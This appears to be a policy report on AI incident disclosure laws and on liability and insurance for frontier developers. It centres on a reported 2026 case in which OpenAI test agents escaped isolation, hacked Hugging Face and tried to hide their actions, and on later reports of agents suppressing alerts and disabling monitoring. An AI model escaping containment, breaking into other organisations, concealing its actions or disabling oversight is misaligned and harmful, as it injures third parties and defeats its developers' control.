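- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
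- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not apply to tests designed to provoke such deception.

Most of these depend on how much harm results. On a natural reading, a model could escape, break into several companies and do $50 million of damage without triggering a report, as long as it injured nobody and did not deceive its developer in the specified way. Like the materiality test in securities law, this threshold keeps the number of reports manageable, but it can exclude near misses that would warn of a worse accident.

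The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. A company with poor monitoring may discover an incident weeks after it happened and still report it on time. If a critical incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

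Prompt reports mainly help contain incidents by giving other people a chance to change passwords or disconnect systems. But SB 53 does not require a developer to warn an organisation attacked by its model, although other laws or contracts may.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents running on those models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and that it had found no effect on other models or datasets that customers use.

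Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agent was responsible, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a longer account in which it attributed the attack primarily to an internal research model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had not released this model, so SB 53 did not yet require a public report on the model's risks.

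Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state also considered the attack below SB 53's threshold for an incident report. The law's definition of an incident helps explain why. Nobody has reported any injuries or anything close to $1 billion in damage. The agents tried to hide what they had done, but deception counts only if it subverts the developer's own controls and materially increases catastrophic risk.

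OpenAI's announcement was therefore voluntary under SB 53, but the company had little control over the timing because Hugging Face had already gone public and was investigating. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has also said that it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A legal duty to report within 72 hours, or even one hour, could not have produced an earlier warning, because OpenAI did not know.

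### Incidents that surfaced later

Other incidents became public over the following months, not always through the developer. Reuters reported on 29 July that OpenAI's agent had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal (Branch, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*).

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who disclosed or reported it |
|---|---|---|
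| 16 July | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's agent was responsible | OpenAI |
| 29 July | The agent had also compromised a customer of Modal | Reuters |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models had breached three organisations | Anthropic |
| 26 August | A fuller account of the July attack | OpenAI |
| Early October | Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI |
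| 16 November | OpenAI had counted more than 80 losses of control | California's attorney general |

The Australian case suggests that a government may wait weeks for a warning that AI models have accessed its data. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes California's allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. In the complaint, the California Attorney General lists foreign government databases of sensitive health information among the targets that OpenAI and others identified only after that attack. If these include the Australian sites, OpenAI could not have alerted Australia until several weeks after the access. A duty to notify victims would help here only if the developer also had to look for intrusions by its own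 models.

According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic itself disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April, so the earliest incidents were at least three months old. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which may have prompted Anthropic to check its records or made an admission less damaging because Anthropic would not be the only company making one. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* reports that Meta and Google have also disclosed similar attacks by their models.

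By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had told investigators about more than 80, according to International Business Times UK. At most about a third of the known total was public. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and many may have been minor, but outsiders cannot check this without more detail. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the attorney general accuses OpenAI of failing to provide that detail.

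OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, and had worked constructively with the attorney general.

### How officials responded

In August, a coalition of 15 states called on OpenAI to be more transparent (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). California opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September the California Attorney General announced a subpoena for information in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November.

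Both of the state's claims rely on older and broader laws than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing, in violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and that unsafe testing created a public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

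The size of those penalties would depend on what a court counts as a violation. The total would be only $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, but it could be vastly larger if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading assurance. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might affect the company's risk-taking more directly than a penalty of either size.

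California is also considering rules that go beyond disclosure. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations from 18 November for wider incident reporting, independent testing during training and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. In Fuchs and colleagues' terms, these proposals would add a minimum standard of care to a system that has relied mainly on disclosure.

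### Did publicity restrain the developers?

OpenAI slowed some of its work after the July attack became public. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent escaped during another training run on 20 September, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal safety tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

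These decisions fit the view that disclosure and reputation restrain developers. Delays hurt a company that is competing with rivals, but OpenAI accepted several while journalists, officials and customers were watching. It also promised more isolated test environments and closer monitoring.

However, OpenAI's reported revenue does not suggest that customers left in large numbers. The Business Times (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, reported in August that revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported a higher figure in late September, citing unnamed sources. The two figures may not be directly comparable. Customers had little reason to leave, since the victims were mostly other organisations and the agents that attacked them came from research tests, not from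 the products customers were buying.

How investors reacted is less clear. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of that money was probably invested before anyone knew about the attack, so the total cannot show whether investors cared about it.

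The September escape also came after OpenAI had tightened its security. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Publicity may have made managers willing to spend more on safety without ensuring that their precautions worked.

On balance, there is some evidence that exposure makes managers more cautious about particular projects, at least for a time, but very little that customers will force them to be cautious by taking their business elsewhere. Bigoni and colleagues' experiment is a poor guide here because its funders could lose their own money and no official could sue on behalf of outsiders.

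### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of disclosure

The attack was disclosed almost as soon as it happened, so OpenAI's managers and the public learned at about the same time that the company's models could escape. The managers may therefore have paused training because the discovery alarmed them, rather than because the public knew about it. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what similar companies did after similar attacks that stayed secret, which are the cases outsiders are least likely to find.

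There is also no good comparison group like the national banks in Granja's study. The leading American developers are all subject to SB 53, and several of them disclosed incidents within months of each other. A future study might compare companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but there may be too few of them for a reliable estimate.

By late September, OpenAI also faced bad publicity, a coalition of state attorneys general, an investigation and the prospect of stricter laws. It is hard to say which of these led to a given pause, and some would not have existed without the publicity.

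Incident counts are hard to interpret. A rise from 27 reported incidents to 80 could mean that models were becoming more dangerous, that the company was running more tests, or that it was looking harder and reporting more honestly. A disclosure rule that works well may therefore increase reported incidents at first. Revenue is just as hard to interpret, because better models attract customers and sales might have grown even faster without the bad news.

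### How disclosure can help a negligence claim

A disclosure rule may have a slower effect through the courts. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that published voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can help American courts decide what reasonable care means.

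Suppose a developer could have spent $2 million on isolating its tests, which would have cut the chance of a $100 million break-in from 5% to 1%. The precaution would have prevented $4 million of expected harm, so a court that compared costs and benefits would probably find the developer unreasonable for omitting it. But a victim may not know what the precaution would have cost or how well it would have worked. If several rivals have published frameworks that include it, the victim can at least show that it was practical, and published test results may help show that it was effective.

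A company may be found negligent even if its rivals were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugboats did not carry one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo it might have saved. OpenAI argues that California has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. In a negligence case, that argument would not settle whether OpenAI's precautions had been reasonable, though California is not suing for negligence.

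A developer's own statements, including honest warnings about risk, can also become evidence against it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and gave misleading assurances about its tests. The complaint also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps the state argue that the attack was foreseeable.

The RAISE Act does not let victims sue a developer for violating the Act, but it preserves their other legal remedies. A victim might still use a published framework as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. Disclosure therefore gives third parties some benefit, even though they have no investment to withdraw. They must still find out which model harmed them and prove that carelessness caused the harm, and they can collect damages only if the company they sue can pay.

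### Why firms may write less down

Companies have a reason to produce fewer documents if those documents help people sue them. Schwarcz and Wolff describe this problem in cybersecurity, where the lawyers who oversee investigations sometimes do not want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place, because it could come out in court. Insurers then struggle to learn which safeguards work.

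AI developers could respond in the same way. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company might carry out fewer formal assessments. Because developers must follow the frameworks they publish, a lawyer may advise them to promise "appropriate monitoring" instead of a human reviewer for every high-risk test. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI's own count. A company that kept no such count would have had less to disclose and might have looked safer.

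Kierans and colleagues argue that good records protect careful companies by helping them prove they acted reasonably. They cite research in the nuclear industry by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and concluded that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk can considerably reduce its liability. This is plausible for a company that has taken good precautions. But a careless company has more to fear from its own records, so if documentation is voluntary, the companies outsiders most need information about are likely to document the least.

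Legislators can reduce this problem by specifying what companies must record and by giving companies a reason to keep good records. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws from September 2026 that do some of this. Neither requires developers to be audited, but under one, an audit can help limit liability for harm. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a developer could not destroy the only copy.

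SB 53 also protects employees who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An employee may know about an escape that is missing from the official logs. But employees have to notice the problem and be willing to report it. An auditor who visits once a year may also miss an incident that nobody recorded.

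## Liability, insurance and proposed financial backing rules for frontier AI developers

An outsider who wins a lawsuit against an AI developer still has to collect the money. As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China appears to require frontier AI developers to hold capital, insurance or a bond against harm from their models. In July 2025, the European Commission formally withdrew a proposed AI liability directive, one part of the EU's plan in this area, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. China encourages insurers to cover AI companies, but mainly to speed up the adoption of AI.

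American legislators have focused on when a developer should be liable. In October 2026, Senators Hawley and Murphy announced a bill on hacking by AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable precautions when they had reason to know that an agent could hack. Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026) reports on a draft House bill that would make it easier to sue developers. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* describes Senate talks about letting the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers are taking reasonable care.

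A bill that Illinois senators considered in spring 2026 would shield developers from liability for disasters, such as those causing at least $1 billion of property damage, if they had published safety plans and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

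As described in news reports, none of these proposals would require developers to set money aside. More broadly, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that follow industry practice became law.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Developers can buy insurance voluntarily. Trout describes three common types of policy that might cover an AI accident. An errors and omissions policy may pay if an AI agent gives a customer wrong information, a general liability policy may pay if AI in a physical product injures someone, and some cyber policies may pay if AI creates a security flaw. Few of these policies mention AI, but when Trout wrote in 2025, brokers generally expected them to cover the kinds of accident that had happened by then.

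Insurers are now trying to limit this unplanned cover. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI from policies in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes two standard forms that insurers have been able to use since January. One excludes generative AI from cover for bodily injury and advertising injury, while the other still covers bodily injury. Insurers may never apply an approved exclusion, and AIG, another large insurer, said it had no immediate plans to apply its own.

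Frontier developers can buy little cover compared with the claims they face. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Specialist AI insurers usually offer no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. Ordinary policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, according to Trout, so they would not pay for many of the worst possible AI disasters.

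Insurers fear many losses from one cause more than a single large loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims from the failure of one widely used model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million every year. If all the businesses rely on the same model, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion at once. The insurer needs far more capital in the second case, although its average annual cost is the same.

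### Why a valuable company may be unable to pay

A developer's market valuation overstates what victims could collect. It reflects the profits that investors expect, and a disaster could destroy much of that profit. Trout notes that a start-up's assets are mostly intangible, such as algorithms and a brand, or consist of its employees' skills. Victims cannot seize those skills, and employees are free to join a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

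A developer's valuation can far exceed what it could pay victims after a disaster. Investors value a hypothetical developer at $800 billion. It has $45 billion in cash and computing equipment that cost $60 billion, and it owes $25 billion to lenders who have first claim on the equipment. After a disaster, demand for AI falls and the equipment sells for only $30 billion. The lenders take $25 billion of that, which leaves $5 billion and the $45 billion in cash for victims. The total of $50 billion is a sixteenth of the developer's former valuation.

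Victims might do better if the business survived. Investors might pay a $20 billion bill to save a company still worth $200 billion, or victims might receive shares in it through bankruptcy. But nobody would put in another $450 billion to save it.

Trout's figures from mid-2025 show that developers differ greatly in their ability to pay for an accident. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion but probably lacked the cash to pay $20 billion immediately. Its revenue has grown enormously since then, but so has the potential cost of an accident as its models have become more capable. If a rich company does its AI work through a subsidiary, claimants may also be unable to recover money from the parent, because limited liability normally protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts.

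A bank-style capital ratio would not ensure that a frontier AI developer could pay for a disaster it caused. The hypothetical developer's owners have funded about 76% of its $105 billion in assets, a much larger share than banks' owners must usually fund, yet it could pay for only a tenth of a $500 billion disaster. It could also spend its cash on training its next model for some time before breaching the ratio. A more suitable rule would base the required amount on the harm the developer could do and keep that money available through insurance or a protected fund.

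### What insurance would change for one developer

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.3% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and a precaution would cut this to 0.2%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance or size of such a disaster. The precaution prevents $500 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so the precaution saves it $50 million a year. If the precaution costs $120 million a year, the developer has no financial reason to take it.

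Now suppose the law makes the developer buy $100 billion of cover on top of its own assets. If the insurer charges exactly the expected payout and can verify the precaution, taking it cuts the premium from $300 million to $200 million. The precaution is now worth about $150 million to the developer, so the developer has reason to buy it. If the insurer cannot verify the precaution, taking it does not change the premium, and the developer still has no reason to pay for it.

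Nobody sells $100 billion of cover to one company. Commercial insurers might manage about $20 billion, which would add only $20 million in premium discounts to the value of the precaution. The minimum cover Trout proposes, about $2 billion, would add $2 million. The discounts could be larger, because actual premiums exceed the expected payout. But for a disaster of this size, insurance would probably have to change a developer's conduct mainly through inspections and policy conditions.

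### Proving who caused the harm

Insurance adds to a developer's incentive to take precautions only if the developer expects to be liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that making insurance compulsory would not remove this limitation, because premiums reflect the claims an insurer expects to pay, not the harm a developer does. If victims could prove their case after only one disaster in ten, a precaution that prevents $100 million in expected harm would save the developer only $10 million in premiums.

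Liability could be difficult to prove because, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, victims may never learn that an attacker used AI to find a software flaw and write malware to exploit it. Trout also doubts that courts could hold developers liable for many harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact.

Weil and Arnold expect that people will generally be able to trace AI harms to particular systems. The attack on Hugging Face gives this view some support, since OpenAI identified its own agent, but a company with poorer records might not have known its agent was responsible.

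Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a developer had been careless. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises the advocacy group's model bill, which would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill covers events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, do at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. If several frontier developers helped to build a model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them. Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and a developer with $50 billion still could not pay a $500 billion claim.

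### Compulsory insurance

Trout's 2024 proposal, which drew on the American nuclear industry, combined liability with insurance. Developers would be strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, and nobody else would be liable. His 2025 paper is mainly about how to design the insurance requirement.

He proposes that the law apply only to the few developers at the frontier and cover only specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of insurance from an insurer with a strong credit rating. The policy could not exclude harm from failures of critical infrastructure or from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers would pay premiums to the insurer, which would compensate the victims.

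Insurers would be reluctant to sell such policies. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects a premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and little cover above $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. If the chance of a full payout were 0.3%, the expected cost would be $6 million, so nearly all of the premium would pay for uncertainty, expenses and profit.

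The government might therefore have to help create an insurer. Trout would first encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to them. If they could not agree, the government would make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association. He expects the association to charge more and do less to prevent accidents than the mutual would, which would give developers a reason to cooperate on the mutual. They could also lend it their engineers to help assess the risks.

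Trout thinks a broad requirement for about $100 million of cover would achieve much less, because many businesses would buy small policies, insurers would have little reason to study any one business closely, and most policies would exclude catastrophes.

He thinks developers neglect safety largely because they are racing one another, because rivals can copy their safety research, and because founders are overconfident. His main argument for insurance rests on these problems rather than on developers being judgment-proof. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. This is a good reason to doubt that a simple asset requirement would work, but also that a $200 million premium would change their minds. An insurer would have to influence them by inspecting their work and refusing cover if they ignored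 its advice.

### Insurers or certifiers chosen by developers

Some legislators would rather rely on private certifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July that would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has approved a pilot scheme in which certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.

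Weil objects that a certifier paid by the developer it inspects has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities could similarly shop around for the credit-rating agency that gave the best rating. Governments could revoke the licences of lenient certifiers, but they would need the technical expertise that certifiers are supposed to supply. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill would have the GAO report each year on whether the auditors remain independent. This might expose a pattern of leniency, but a yearly report deters leniency less than losing money on every bad judgment.

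Weil would require developers to insure their liability because an insurer, unlike a certifier, loses money if it misjudges a developer. The insurer could hire the same experts as a certifier. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but it would not have to decide which models were safe. Developers would also remain liable, whereas a certification scheme that limits liability may encourage them to do only what certification requires.

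Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products for safety. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil argues that this still works because their customers want safe products. Customer demand may not protect the victims of an AI-driven cyberattack, who may not be the developer's customers. Trout, Dattani and Kvist make a similar historical case in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, and add that America's first mutual fire insurer encouraged people in Philadelphia to build with brick. All three have worked for or with a company that insures AI. A few successes also cannot show how often insurers fail to improve safety.

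Insurers can be lenient too, because they compete for customers. A lenient insurer will soon lose money if claims are frequent, but it may collect premiums for decades before a rare disaster. If the damages exceed its assets, the insurer is judgment-proof as well. Weil accepts this, and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones. He would also keep public oversight for the most extreme risks.

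### Could insurers recognise a careful developer?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could do this, because they largely failed to do it with cyber risks. Insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. They judged customers' security mostly from questionnaires, which often missed how companies had set up their defences. More intrusive checks might have driven customers to competitors. Premiums therefore depended mainly on a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower them.

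Insurers may find AI risks hard to assess because experts disagree about which safeguards work and few insurers employ people who can evaluate a frontier model. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that insurers cannot properly evaluate models with restricted access, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help developers limit their legal liability, for example by bringing in lawyers soon after an accident, but not to make accidents less likely.

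Trout replies that a government agency would face many of the same difficulties. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's operations would discourage some expansion, though it would not reward care. Trout expects closer inspections under his proposal than in cyber insurance, because an insurer with a few very large policies has more at stake in each. Research on pollution offers some support, as insurance appears to have made firms more careful about catastrophic leaks, but sometimes less careful about small, frequent releases.

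Weil argues that insurers can set a price without long records. They covered satellite launches before they had a history of losses, and nuclear power stations when the industry was new. They charge more when they are unsure, which gives developers a reason to let outsiders test their models. If such tests persuaded the insurer to cut the $200 million premium to $150 million, the developer would save $50 million, far more than the $2 million the precaution would save it at a fair price. But the lower premium rewards the developer for reassuring its insurer, which is useful only if the tests can reveal real danger.

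Trout's review of past cases suggests that insurers are better at pricing dangers they have already identified, even if the odds are uncertain. They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. Trout would therefore require insurers to search systematically for new threats. Schwarcz and Wolff would have regulators collect incident reports instead of waiting for insurers to do it. The two ideas are compatible, and a disclosure rule could supply much of the evidence insurers need.

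### Making rival developers share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes catastrophic harm and cannot pay for all of it, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. In the paper's example, a developer causes $500 billion of harm but has only $50 billion, so its rivals share the remaining $450 billion. A formula would set each rival's share by its riskiness, using measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. American states have similar arrangements to pay the customers of failed insurance companies.

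The precaution that saves the developer $50 million a year would save its rivals a combined $450 million, so they would have a strong reason to demand it or even pay for it. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on standards and perhaps form a mutual insurer. But each rival might leave the monitoring to the others, and the developer might not want competitors to inspect its research. Agreements between competitors can also break antitrust law. Friedman suggests an exemption for safety agreements, but Hawley has rejected the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies, according to MeriTalk.

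Sharing losses usually encourages carelessness. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the developer has spent everything it has. The developer would still lose its $50 billion, so it would have at least as much reason to be careful as it does today. He is open to exceptions in which the developer repays its rivals over time, because a bankrupt developer's technology might go to a less scrupulous company. An exception would protect the developer's safety work, but it would also give its owners less reason to fear a disaster.

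The rivals might not have $450 billion either, and a bill of that size could ruin several of them at once. The law could cap each company's share, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear reactors, but more of the harm would then go uncompensated.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also raise money from investors before a disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money pays for damage and the investors lose that amount. Because the money is already set aside, victims do not depend on an insurer or a rival developer being able to pay.

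Independent assessors would rate each developer's precautions on a safety index, and developers with better ratings would pay investors less. The proposal assumes an expected yearly loss of 2% of the fund, plus an extra return to investors of four to six times that amount, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. If the extra return were five times the expected loss, cutting the chance of a full payout by 0.1 percentage points would save $3 million a year on a $500 million bond. That is much more than the $500,000 drop in expected payouts, but far less than the $500 million of harm prevented.

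The market for AI catastrophe bonds could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, according to the proposal, especially if governments made the bonds compulsory. Growth might be harder than it was for hurricane bonds, because a hurricane rarely affects the whole stock market, while an AI disaster would probably hit AI shares at the same time as the bonds. Investors could bet against technology shares to protect themselves, at some cost. The proposal treats a lack of buyers as a possible warning that AI is riskier than developers claim, but investors might also stay away because they already own too many AI shares.

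Choosing the event that releases the money is also difficult. If investors lose their money only after a court awards damages, victims may wait years. An automatic trigger, such as an AI agent gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would release the money sooner but might miss a disaster that happened another way. A trigger based on industry-wide losses avoids disputes over blame but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. The safety index could have the same problem as Weil's certifiers if developers chose or paid the people who rated them.

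### Harm that no private fund could cover

Friedman and Weil cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Trout puts the total surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so no private arrangement could pay for an AI-assisted pandemic on that scale. Weil answers that many precautions against smaller accidents, such as preventing the theft of models and containing them during tests, also make the largest disasters less likely. This is plausible for an escaped model, but less so for a danger that doesn't cause smaller accidents first.

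Weil also proposes that courts impose punitive damages after near misses. Suppose a careless practice has a 0.1% chance each year of causing the $500 billion disaster and a 1% chance of causing a near miss. The developer can pay only $50 billion after the disaster, so others bear the remaining $450 billion, or an expected $450 million a year. A $45 billion penalty for each near miss would add the same $450 million a year to the developer's expected costs. The developer could just afford it, but a judge might hesitate to impose it when little harm had occurred.

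Governments could cover losses beyond what companies and insurers can pay. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop, partly modelled on the nuclear scheme, but warns that AI is harder to insure than reactors. The United States has only about a hundred power reactors, all in known places, whereas one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. A free government guarantee would also encourage risk-taking. In earlier work, Trout suggested that the government charge developers premiums for this cover and spend the money on safety, so that developers would pay something for risks that no private insurer would accept.

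### The cost to smaller developers

A $200 million premium would be 0.5% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, but 20% for one with $1 billion. Rich developers might also avoid buying insurance from outsiders by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. CSIS reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have explored this option. Trout would not let captives satisfy the requirement, because they would do little to challenge the parent's judgment and would leave smaller developers to find cover on their own.

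He suggests that if the law applied to smaller developers, the required cover could rise with the scale of their activities. Weil is less concerned about developers that cannot afford the premium, because he thinks the premium should stop them from doing things whose risks outweigh their benefits. That is persuasive when the premium reflects real danger, but a premium that mostly reflects the insurer's uncertainty could shut out a careful newcomer while a richer and more reckless company pays and carries on. Basing the required cover on revenue would help the newcomer, but a company with little revenue can still train a dangerous model, so it would be better to base the cover on what the model can do.
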